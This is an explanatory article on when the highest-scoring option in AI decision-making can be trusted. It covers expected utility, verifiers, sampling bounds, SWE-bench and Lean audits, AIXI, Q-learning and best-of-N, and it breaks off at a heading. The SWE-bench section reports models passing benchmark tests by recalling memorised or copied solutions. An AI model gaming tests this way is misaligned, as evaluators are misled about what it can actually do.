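# When to trust the highest-scoring option on a list in AI decision-making

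## What does it mean to choose the highest-scoring option from a list?

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems make decisions by listing options, giving each a numerical score, and acting on the one with the highest score. A delivery robot can compare routes this way, and a chess program can compare moves. A system built on a language model may write several answers to one question and return the one that another program rates highest. Whether the highest-scoring option is the right one depends on what the list contains and what the scores measure.

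An *option* is any item on the list, such as an action, an answer, a hypothesis or a plan. Its *score* is the number the system computes to rank it. Its *true value* is how good or correct it is by the standard the chooser cares about, whether or not anyone can measure it. The two can differ, and a system normally uses a score because it cannot measure true value directly. For example, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes a program that repairs software. For each reported fault, the program generates ten candidate edits along with tests, keeps the three edits that pass the most tests, and then selects one of them in a further step. When the program narrows the ten edits to three, an edit's score is the number of tests it passes, and its true value is whether it repairs the fault. Because a language model wrote the tests, an edit could pass all of them without repairing the fault.

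### The argmax procedure

Mathematicians call the operation *argmax*, short for "argument of the maximum". It returns the option with the largest score, while max returns the score itself. If options A, B and C score 8, 7 and 5, argmax returns A and max returns 8. The university course text *Making decisions* compares them to the two coordinates of a peak on a graph, with max giving the height and argmax the position.

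A simple program for argmax loops through the list. It starts with no leading option and a highest score of minus infinity, which any finite score will exceed. For each option, it computes the score and compares it with the highest so far. If the new score is larger, the program records that option as the leader and its score as the highest. After checking every option, it returns the leader. With A, B and C, A becomes the leader with a score of 8, and the program returns A because the other scores, 7 and 5, are lower.

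Choosing the highest-scoring option doesn't test whether its score is high. Subtracting 100 from every score would leave the choice unchanged, and if the list has only one option, the procedure selects it however badly it scores. The procedure also can't reject every option unless the designer adds "none of these" to the list with its own score.

When two options share the top score, the loop returns the earlier one, because an equal score does not exceed the leader's. If the programmer had written "at least as large" instead of "larger", the loop would return the later one. The documentation of NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, specifies the first of the tied items. MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning framework, does not guarantee this on the company's Ascend chips. The tie rule therefore depends on the implementation, and the order of the list can determine the decision even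 when it has nothing to do with quality. *Making decisions* suggests drawing at random among the tied options instead, with equal probability. This limits the loss from small mistakes in the scores and makes the choice harder for an opponent to predict.

### Three senses of "correct"

Now suppose that A, B and C each have a true value as well as a score, and that a fourth option, D, exists but isn't on the list.

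| Option | On the list? | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 8 | 6 |
| B | yes | 7 | 7 |
| C | yes | 5 | 3 |
| D | no | none | 9 |

Argmax returns A, which has a true value of 6. If "correct" means *best on the list*, A is the wrong choice because B has a true value of 7. If it means *best of all possible options*, A is wrong because D, which is not on the list, has a true value of 9. If it means *true or good enough*, A is correct for a chooser who needs a true value of at least 5.

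These senses differ in other ways too. For a factual question, the true value is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every answer on the list is wrong, they all tie at 0, so each is the "best on the list" even though none is true. A minimum score is also not the same as a minimum true value, since a system that accepted anything scoring at least 5 would accept C, which has a true value of 3.

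Concluding that the top-scoring option is correct therefore requires assuming that the list contains the right option (*coverage*) and that the score puts that option first (*ranking*). Both assumptions fail in the example, where A falls 3 points short of D. One of those points is a ranking error, because a better score would have led to B. The other two are a coverage error, because D is not on the list, and rescoring A, B and C cannot recover them. If D were added to the list, it would win only if it scored above 8.

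*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) measures the same division in language models. It considers a system that draws K answers to each question and selects the one with the highest score (argmax). Pass@K, a measure of coverage, is the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the K. The success rate is the share of questions for which the selected answer is correct. It can never exceed Pass@K, and it equals Pass@K only if a correct answer gets the highest score whenever the list contains one. The paper calls the difference between the two the generation-verification gap. If Pass@K were 80% and the success rate 60%, then 20% of the questions would fail because the list had no correct answer, and another 20% because the system selected a wrong answer when a correct one was on the list. The choice of scoring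 model can matter a great deal, since success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points among the individual models the paper compared.

### Rational agents and expected utility

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, builds its standard account of rationality on argmax. Russell and Song, in *Rational Decisions*, a set of lecture slides for an AI course at Berkeley, put the principle this way: a rational agent should choose the action that maximises its expected utility, "given its knowledge". Utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act:

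EU(a) = Σ P(o, given a) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o

chosen action = argmax of EU(a), over the available actions a

If several acts tie for the top, any of them will do.

The textbook chapter *One-Off Decisions* uses the example of a delivery robot that has to reach the mail room and may fall down the stairs on the way. The chance of an accident is 20% on the short route and 1% on the long one. The robot can also wear pads, which slow it down but soften a fall. Each outcome has a utility, from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best.

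| Option | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Short way, pads | 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 95 | 83 |
| Short way, no pads | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 100 | 80.6 |
| Long way, no pads | 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 80 | 79.2 |
| Long way, pads | 0.01 × 30 + 0.99 × 75 | 74.55 |

Argmax returns the short way with pads. This result depends on the ranking assumption because it uses 20% as the chance of an accident on the short way. If the real chance were below about 13.5%, leaving the pads behind would have the higher expected utility, and a robot still using 20% would choose wrongly even though its calculation was correct.

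The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a walker faces a 60% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but the expected utility is 4 for taking the umbrella and 4.4 for leaving it. A designer who ranks every outcome correctly can still get the wrong action by misjudging how much better one outcome is than another.

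The phrase "available actions" raises the issue of coverage. According to *One-Off Decisions*, basic decision theory assumes that agents know what actions they can carry out. This assumption is harmless for a robot with two routes and one set of pads. But if the building also had a lift that nobody had told the robot about, the lift would be missing from its table. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* counts such omissions among the ways in which real people depart from the model. In its example, someone walks along the highway because the nicer route through the park never comes to mind. This is a mistake, because the park was the better option by that person's own beliefs and desires.

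Even with a complete list and well-judged probabilities, a rational choice may not turn out to be the best one. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) describe a pedestrian who sensibly crosses a street and is hit by a cargo door falling from an aircraft. They argue that crossing was rational because rationality concerns expected success given what the agent has perceived. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* opens with a case in which the agent knows in advance that the rational choice won't be the best one. Rising water threatens ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuer has enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and blocking neither kills one. If the rescuer thinks the two shafts are equally likely, blocking either one saves five miners on average, and blocking neither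 saves nine. Scored by expected survivors, the highest-scoring option is to block neither, although the rescuer is certain that one of the other two options would save everyone.

### Language models, reward models and verifiers

In recent AI systems, the options are often pieces of text produced by a *language model*. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it, by giving a probability to every possible next word. In their example, the word after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words.) To write text, the system draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next word. Because the words are drawn at random,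 the same question can produce a different answer each time, and repeating it produces a list of answers. Generating N answers and keeping the one with the highest score is called best-of-N sampling.

A *reward model* is a trained model that takes a question and an answer and returns a score as a stand-in for human judgement or correctness. A *verifier* is a procedure that checks whether an answer is correct. Saad-Falcon and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any function that scores answers, including reward models, and reserve "oracle verifier" for one that is never wrong. Their main example of an oracle is Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but only those written in its own formal language. Human judges can assess a much wider range of answers, but they are expensive and inconsistent. Reward models can score almost any kind of answer, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues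 describe their scores as noisy and often poorly calibrated, with many wrong answers marked as right.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses four kinds of verifier. The first checks whether the answer matches the known correct answer character for character. The second checks whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. The third is a language model acting as judge, which receives the question, the correct answer and the proposed answer, and replies "YES" or "NO". The fourth, for programming tasks, runs the code and passes it if every test case succeeds. The first and third need the correct answer in advance, and the second needs an expression to compare with. These three suit training and exams, where the correct answer is known, but don't directly help with a question that nobody has answered.

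Even when a verifier has the answer key, it can violate the ranking assumption. *VerifyBench* (2025), a test of verifiers across several subjects, describes rule-based verifiers as efficient but brittle, since they may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. If the key reads "1/2" and the model writes "0.5", an exact match fails and the correct option scores zero.

### Searching long lists

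The argmax loop scores every option, which is practical for four robot plans but infeasible for most problems of interest. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a world that can be in any of 100 states at each moment, which has 100 to the power of 10 possible histories of ten steps. A computer that scored a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years. Text has far more possibilities, since with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 100-token strings has about 470 digits.

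Practical systems therefore take shortcuts, some of which still guarantee finding the highest-scoring option. A Sudoku solver uses the rules of the puzzle to eliminate whole groups of grids without checking each one, and it finds the same solution as an exhaustive search would. Other shortcuts can miss the best option. When the options consist of adjustable numbers, a program can repeatedly make whichever small change raises the score fastest. This method, called hill climbing, can stop at an option that scores higher than similar ones even though a better one exists elsewhere. A planner may look only a few steps ahead. A system that samples ten answers from a language model examines only ten of the enormous number of possible strings, drawn according to the model's probabilities.

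Maximising expected utility does not require an exhaustive search. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the principle specifies which act a rational agent chooses but leaves open how the agent arrives at it. Habits and rules of thumb may lead to the same act with much less effort. But when the shortcut is to search only some of the options, the list that matters for the coverage assumption contains only the options the search reached. If a language model could have written a correct answer but did not do so in ten attempts, that answer cannot be chosen, just as D cannot.

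## When does the highest score guarantee the right answer?

The highest-scoring option is certain to be right when the list includes every option and each score equals the option's true value. Some games and puzzles meet both conditions. Elsewhere, a guarantee has to rely on a weaker condition, such as a test that no wrong answer can pass or a known limit on the errors in the scores.

### Complete lists with exact scores

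Checkers (draughts) has a finite number of positions, and its rules fix the result of every finished game, so a computer can score positions by working backwards from the end. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a losing position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a winning position. The remaining positions are draws. Once the computer has scored the position after each legal move, the list is complete and the scores are exact, so no move can achieve a better result against perfect play than the highest-scoring move.

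Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, too many to score one by one. Schaeffer and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, computed the exact result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all, and connected these to the start of the game by searching forwards. The forward search could skip most positions because proving that a player can at least draw requires only one adequate reply to each of the opponent's moves. They found that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. In chess, exact scores exist only for positions with few pieces left. In other positions, a chess program estimates its scores, so its top-scoring move is not guaranteed to be the best.

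Some logic puzzles are small enough to search by hand. Suppose everyone on an island either always tells the truth or always lies. Anna and Ben live there, and Anna says that at least one of the two is a liar.

| Anna | Ben | Anna's statement | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| truthful | truthful | false | no |
| truthful | liar | true | yes |
| liar | truthful | true | no |
| liar | liar | true | no |

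Anna must be truthful and Ben a liar. Because the table covers every case, it also establishes that the puzzle has no other solution.

A complete search can also prove that an answer doesn't exist. Puzzle makers had found many Sudoku puzzles with 17 clues and a single solution, but none with 16. In *There Is No 16-Clue Sudoku*, McGuire, Tugemann and Civario (2012) used a computer to search every completed grid for 16 clues that would determine the rest, and found none. There are about 5.5 billion such grids, if those that differ only by relabelling or rearrangement count as one. Failed attempts to construct a 16-clue puzzle couldn't have proved that none exists, because the next attempt might have succeeded.

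### Exact verifiers and incomplete lists

Finding a right answer often requires much less than a complete search. Anyone who guesses that Anna is truthful and Ben is a liar can check the guess against the puzzle without looking at the other three cases. Multiplying 83 by 97 proves that they are factors of 8,051, whether the numbers came from a careful calculation, a lucky guess or a language model that is usually wrong.

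A verifier is *sound* if it never passes a wrong answer. Every answer it passes is therefore correct, however short the list was. A sound verifier may still reject some correct answers, so the system loses answers it could have used, but those that pass are no less reliable. The system must still check that the top-scoring answer passed, because argmax returns an answer even when all of them fail.

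This guarantee covers only the property that the verifier checks. Suppose a delivery company wants a route to 30 addresses that is shorter than 100 km. Adding up the distances is enough to verify a proposed route. If the company wants the shortest possible route, the sum isn't enough, because a shorter route might be missing from the list. The company would also need a proof that no route can be shorter than some limit. If that limit is 92 km and the proposed route is 92 km long, the route is optimal, and the company doesn't need to list the others.

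### Scores with a limited error

Most scores are not exact, but a limit on their errors still supports a guarantee. Suppose that every score is within e of the option's true value. Write s for score and v for true value, and let w be the option with the highest score and b the best option on the list. Then:

v(w) ≥ s(w) − e ≥ s(b) − e ≥ v(b) − 2e

The left-hand step holds because w's score exceeds its true value by at most e, the middle step because w has the highest score, and the right-hand step because b's score falls below its true value by at most e. The true value of w is therefore at most 2e below that of b, the best listed option.

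The factor of 2 is necessary. If e is 2, an option worth 10 and an option worth 6 may both score 8. A tie rule could then select the worse one, which is worth 4 points less, or 2e.

A clear lead improves the guarantee. If the winner's score is more than 2e above another option's score, then:

v(w) ≥ s(w) − e > s(other) + e ≥ v(other)

So if the winner leads every other option by more than 2e, where e is the largest error, it is the best on the list. If it leads by a smaller amount d, it falls short of the best by at most 2e − d. For options A, B and C in the earlier table, the largest error is 2 and A leads by 1, so A is at most 3 points worse than the best listed option. Its true value is 1 point below B's.

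An error that is the same for every option leaves the ranking unchanged. The highest-scoring option can fall short of the best one only by as much as the errors differ. If every score is between 1 and 3 points too high, the true value of the highest-scoring option is within 2 points of the best, even though some scores may be off by 3.

The result applies only to options on the list. Covering missing options takes a separate argument that none of them beats the best listed option by more than some amount c. The highest-scoring option is then within c + 2e of the best possible option.

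### Scores from repeated trials

One way to get a limit on the errors is to test each option repeatedly. Suppose a system has n options, such as plans for a robot, and tests each one in m independent trials. Each trial gives a result between 0 and 1, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An option's score is the average of its m results, and its true value is the average that an unlimited number of trials would give.

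Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, limited the chance that such an average is far off:

P(the error of one score is at least e) ≤ 2 exp(−2me²)

The proof bounds the chance of an overestimate, then doubles that bound to include underestimates. The total error is the sum of the m deviations from the true value. For any positive λ, the average of exp(λ × total error) is a product of m factors, one per trial, because the trials are independent. Each factor is at most exp(λ²/8) when results lie between 0 and 1. An overestimate of e or more makes the total error at least m × e, so its probability is at most exp(mλ²/8 − λme). This bound is smallest at λ = 4e, where it equals exp(−2me²).

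That covers one option, but argmax compares all n of them. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule known as the *union bound*. The chance that any of the n scores is off by e or more is therefore at most 2n exp(−2me²). To keep it below a chosen failure probability δ, the system needs:

m ≥ ln(2n/δ) / (2e²)

Suppose there are 1,000 options, the allowed error in each score is 0.05, and the required confidence is 95%. Then δ is 0.05 and 2n/δ is 40,000. The natural logarithm of 40,000 is about 10.6, and dividing it by 0.005 gives about 2,120 trials per option, or 2.12 million in total. With at least 95% probability, every score is then within 0.05 of its true value, and the winner's true value is within 0.1 of that of the best listed option.

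| Options | Error e | Trials per option, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 738 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 2,120 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 3,501 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 52,984 |

Lengthening the list adds few trials per option, because n appears inside a logarithm. Going from 1,000 options to a million raises the trials per option by only about 65%. But reducing the error to a fifth requires 25 times as many trials.

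The union bound holds even if the options depend on one another, but the trials of any one option must be independent. The trials must also measure the right thing. If a simulator leaves out the stairs, running more trials gives a more precise estimate of the robot's success rate in a building without stairs.

### Concentrating trials on close rivals

Giving every option the same number of trials uses most of them on clearly poor options. The field of *ranking and selection*, which studies how to do better, began with Bechhofer's *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations with Known Variances* (1954). Bechhofer wanted a high *probability of correct selection*, the probability that a procedure picks the best option. No fixed number of trials can guarantee this when the best two options are almost equal, so he asked the user to name the smallest difference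 worth detecting. The procedure then achieves the required probability whenever the best option beats the second best by at least that difference.

A method designed only to select the better option can need far fewer trials than one that limits the error of each score. Suppose two options have normally distributed results with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the user wants to detect a difference of 0.1 with 95% probability. Bechhofer's method needs 136 trials per option. The Hoeffding calculation, with e set to 0.05 and results between 0 and 1, needs 877. It needs more because it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and limits the error of each score, even though only the order of the two matters.

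Bechhofer's 1954 procedure gave every option the same number of trials. Later procedures, including early work such as Paulson's in 1964, drop options along the way. Computer scientists study the same problem as *best-arm identification*, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour, 2006) analyses a simple method. Each round, the method tests every remaining option once and computes a margin of error for the scores so far. It then drops any option whose score is more than two margins below the leader's, and repeats until one option remains.

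A two-round version shows where the saving comes from. Suppose one of 1,000 plans succeeds 90% of the time, nine succeed 75% of the time, and the other 990 succeed 40% of the time. The system doesn't know these rates.

1. It tests every plan 565 times, enough for all the scores to be within 0.1 of the true rates with 97.5% probability. The best plan then scores at least 0.8 and the poor ones at most 0.5. The system drops every plan that scores more than 0.2 below the leader, which removes all 990 poor plans and cannot remove the best.
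2. At most ten plans remain. The system gives each of them 1,337 new trials, enough to bring the errors within 0.05 with 97.5% probability, and takes the highest score.

The two failure probabilities add up to 5%, so the system finds the best plan with at least 95% probability. Running 2,120 trials per plan would give the same guarantee, but it would take 2.12 million trials in total instead of at most 578,370.

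The saving depends on the gaps between the options. The number of trials needed to separate two options is roughly proportional to one over the square of the gap, so halving the gap requires about four times as many trials. If all 1,000 plans were nearly equal, the first round would eliminate few or none, and its trials would add to the total number of trials. The system also has to divide its permitted failure probability among the rounds, as in this example. If it simply stopped the first time one plan seemed clearly ahead, there would be many opportunities for a worse plan to lead by chance.

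### How exact are test suites?

Software tests seem well suited to serve as an exact verifier, since a computer runs them and each one either passes or fails. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for AI coding, relies on them. In each task, a model gets a description of a fault in a real software project and has to edit the code without seeing the tests. It solves the task only if the edited code passes all of them. Because the original version had known defects, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks in 2024 and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

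Even after that review, many of the tests were wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

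- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of the code that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentioned. A correct repair with a different function name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from an edit that had fixed three.
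- Another 5.1% had other flaws.

The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full benchmark. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so it was more likely to find tests that reject correct code than tests that accept faulty code.

Some models passed flawed tests because they had seen the answers during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly call for, and the model recalled it from the project's release history in its written reasoning. Tests like these score a model that remembers the original code above one that doesn't, even when their edits are equally correct.

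OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code for the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. In an earlier audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an individual had judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

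The SWE-bench Pro audit also found tests that were too lenient. The engineers named low coverage, which lets incomplete repairs pass, as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the figure from the agents' review was 4.1%. Coverage here means how much of the requested behaviour the tests check, not whether a list contains a right answer. Tests that are too strict make the system miss correct code, but lenient tests are the more serious defect for someone who wants to trust a passing answer, because they break soundness.

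When correct answers are rare, even a test that passes few wrong answers can pass more wrong answers than correct ones. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is correct, and a test suite passes every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Among 100,000 answers, 100 correct and 999 wrong answers pass, so an answer that passes has about a 9% chance of being correct.

A model can also pass a test by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. A copied repair may work, which is all that a user with a broken program needs, but it is poor evidence that the model can repair a fault nobody has fixed before.

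### What a Lean proof certifies

Formal proof comes much closer to an exact verifier. A person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small core program checks that each step follows from the permitted axioms and rules. The author can mark a gap with "sorry", so anyone relying on the result has to confirm that the proof contains no such gaps and adds no axioms. If the proof passes these checks, the theorem is true as written in Lean, barring a fault in the checking software.

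A theorem as written in Lean can differ from the one its author had in mind. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives. A theorem that involves subtraction may therefore be true in Lean but false under the ordinary reading. Someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one.

A Lean proof also doesn't certify a proof written in English, even when both reach the same theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, tested this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they wrote a proof that factorised the expression wrongly, as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this proof into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof.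 Lean had therefore verified a different argument from the flawed one they supplied.

Bastounis and colleagues attribute this to how such systems work. The AI revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks only whether the code proves the formal theorem. The process doesn't reward staying close to the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the AI has to depart from it to succeed.

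They found similar differences in a major result. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and published a paper with a Lean proof. One estimate in the paper bounds a solution's derivatives up to order m using derivatives of the input up to order m + 4. The corresponding Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker. For another estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method.

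Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the theorem can be well supported even if some steps in the paper are not. A mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's stronger estimate can't rely on Lean's check of the weaker one.

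In October 2026, OpenAI released a much larger set of results, only some of which had Lean proofs. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems on 6 October and withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) says the changes included repaired proofs and corrected claims. Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that outside experts detected the error behind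 the withdrawals.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, and adds that formal checking cannot establish whether a result is new or important. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the proofs that Lean had not checked would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

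OpenAI tried roughly 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If Lean has checked a theorem and the formal statement matches the intended one, the proof is valid however many other attempts failed. The number of attempts matters a great deal for an unchecked manuscript, because a model that attempts thousands of hard problems has thousands of chances to write a convincing proof with a mistake in it, and the reader has to judge how many of those mistakes went undetected.

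## How do AI systems that maximise reward choose their outputs?

Researchers say that many AI systems "maximise reward", a number that measures how well the system did, but they use the phrase for two kinds of system. The first kind scores its options every time it acts and chooses the highest-scoring one (the argmax). A chess program, for example, compares moves before each turn. The second kind is trained using reward but doesn't use it afterwards, and produces an output without listing or scoring alternatives. A chatbot trained on human ratings usually works this way. The guarantees for argmax apply only to the first kind.

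### AIXI and planning in an unknown environment

The delivery robot in the earlier example already had the probability of an accident on each route. In an unfamiliar environment, an agent has to learn such probabilities while it acts. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealised version of such an agent. In each cycle, it chooses the action that maximises its expected total reward, then receives an observation and a reward.

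Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, write the choice as an argmax over a list of policies. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action after any history of actions and observations. If p(j) is the probability that the agent is in environment j, and R(i, j) is the total reward that policy i would earn there, then:

chosen policy = argmax over i of Σ p(j) × R(i, j), summed over the environments j

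AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce. Each extra bit in the program's length halves the environment's initial probability. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces this approach to Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence and Ockham's preference for the simplest.

A small example has two levers and two possible environments, whose programs are 3 and 5 bits long. The environments have weights of 1/8 and 1/32, which normalise to probabilities of 80% and 20%.

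| Policy | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull left | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Always pull right | 6 | 20 | 8.8 |

The agent pulls right. If it then observes something that could not happen in environment 2, only environment 1 remains, and pulling left scores 10 against 6 for pulling right. AIXI explores without a separate instruction to do so because such information can improve later choices. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that an action that reduces uncertainty can raise long-run expected reward, and the argmax accounts for this.

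AIXI achieves the highest possible expected reward on average over all computable environments, but the average uses AIXI's own initial weights, which depend on the language of the programs that describe the environments. Sunehag and Hutter illustrate the problem with a box that contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. The carrot gets a probability of 1/2 if the code first separates fruit from vegetables, but 1/3 if each item has its own symbol.

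A bad choice of weights can do lasting damage. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior", under which the agent strongly believes that it will receive zero reward forever if it departs from an arbitrary policy. As long as the agent expects more reward from following that policy than from departing, it follows the policy and never gathers the evidence that would correct its belief. AIXI's list includes every computable environment and its argmax is exact, but it can still behave badly forever because its scores depend on a poor prior.

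Nobody can build AIXI. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes it as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a program could approach the right answer but never be certain it had reached it. Hutter also defined AIXItl, a computable version with limits on program length and running time. According to Hutter, practical approximations of AIXI have learned to play noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

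### Q-learning

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, avoids modelling the environment. The agent keeps a value, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s. It estimates the total future reward from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After each step the agent updates the value:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less.

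For example, a robot at a junction values turning left at 4 and turning right at 6. It tries turning left, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a place where the best action has a value of 10. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.5, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the value of turning left rises halfway from 4 to 10, to 7. The next time the robot reaches the junction, argmax returns left because 7 is higher than 6.

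The robot would not have learned this if it had always chosen the action with the highest value, because right started with the highest value. This is why Q-learning agents usually take some random actions while they learn. When they act *greedily*, they look up the values for the current situation and take the action with the highest value. Mnih and colleagues (2015), in *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a neural network and applied the method to Atari games, which have at most 18 joystick actions. The list of actions is short and complete, so a wrong choice comes from errors in the learned values. These values tend to be too high because the update takes the maximum of several uncertain estimates.

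### Best-of-N sampling

A language model cannot score every possible answer, so best-of-N draws N answers independently from the base model and scores only those. According to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), early work scored answers against a known truth. Most real questions have no such check, so scoring answers with a learned reward model became standard.

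Selection changes how often each answer reaches the user. Suppose a base model gives one of three answers to a question: a poor one (score 1) 60% of the time, a fair one (score 5) 30% of the time and an excellent one (score 9) 10% of the time. Best-of-4 draws four answers and returns the one with the highest score. It returns the poor answer only if all four draws are poor, which has a probability of 0.6⁴, or 13%. It returns the excellent answer if at least one draw is excellent, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

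| Answer | Score | Base model | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 1 | 60% | 13% | 0.03% |
| Fair | 5 | 30% | 53% | 18.5% |
| Excellent | 9 | 10% | 34% | 81.5% |
| Average score | | 3.0 | 5.9 | 8.3 |

The same reasoning works for any base model and any score. Let u be an answer's *quantile*, the share of the base model's answers that score no higher. If ties are negligible, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 for a single draw. The winner's quantile is below u only if all N draws are below u, which has a probability of u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile:

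density at u = N × u^(N−1)

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from a base model and picks the one with the highest score. When N = 64, the chance that this answer is in the model's top 1% by score is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%, compared with 1% for a single draw. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) describes best-of-N as multiplying the base model's probability of each answer by N × u^(N−1), where u is the fraction of the model's answers that score lower. For N = 64, the multiplier is close to 64 for the highest-scoring answers and less than 10^−17 for an answer with the median score.

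The highest-scoring of N candidates outscores a fresh answer from the base model with probability N/(N + 1). The fresh answer and the N candidates are N + 1 independent draws, each equally likely to score highest, so the fresh answer wins with probability 1/(N + 1). The selected candidate's win rate is therefore 80% at N = 4, 94% at N = 16 and 98.5% at N = 64. Going from 16 to 64 candidates takes four times as much computation and adds less than 5 percentage points. The win rate is based on the score used for selection, so it doesn't measure how often the selected answer is correct.

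### How far selection moves from the base model

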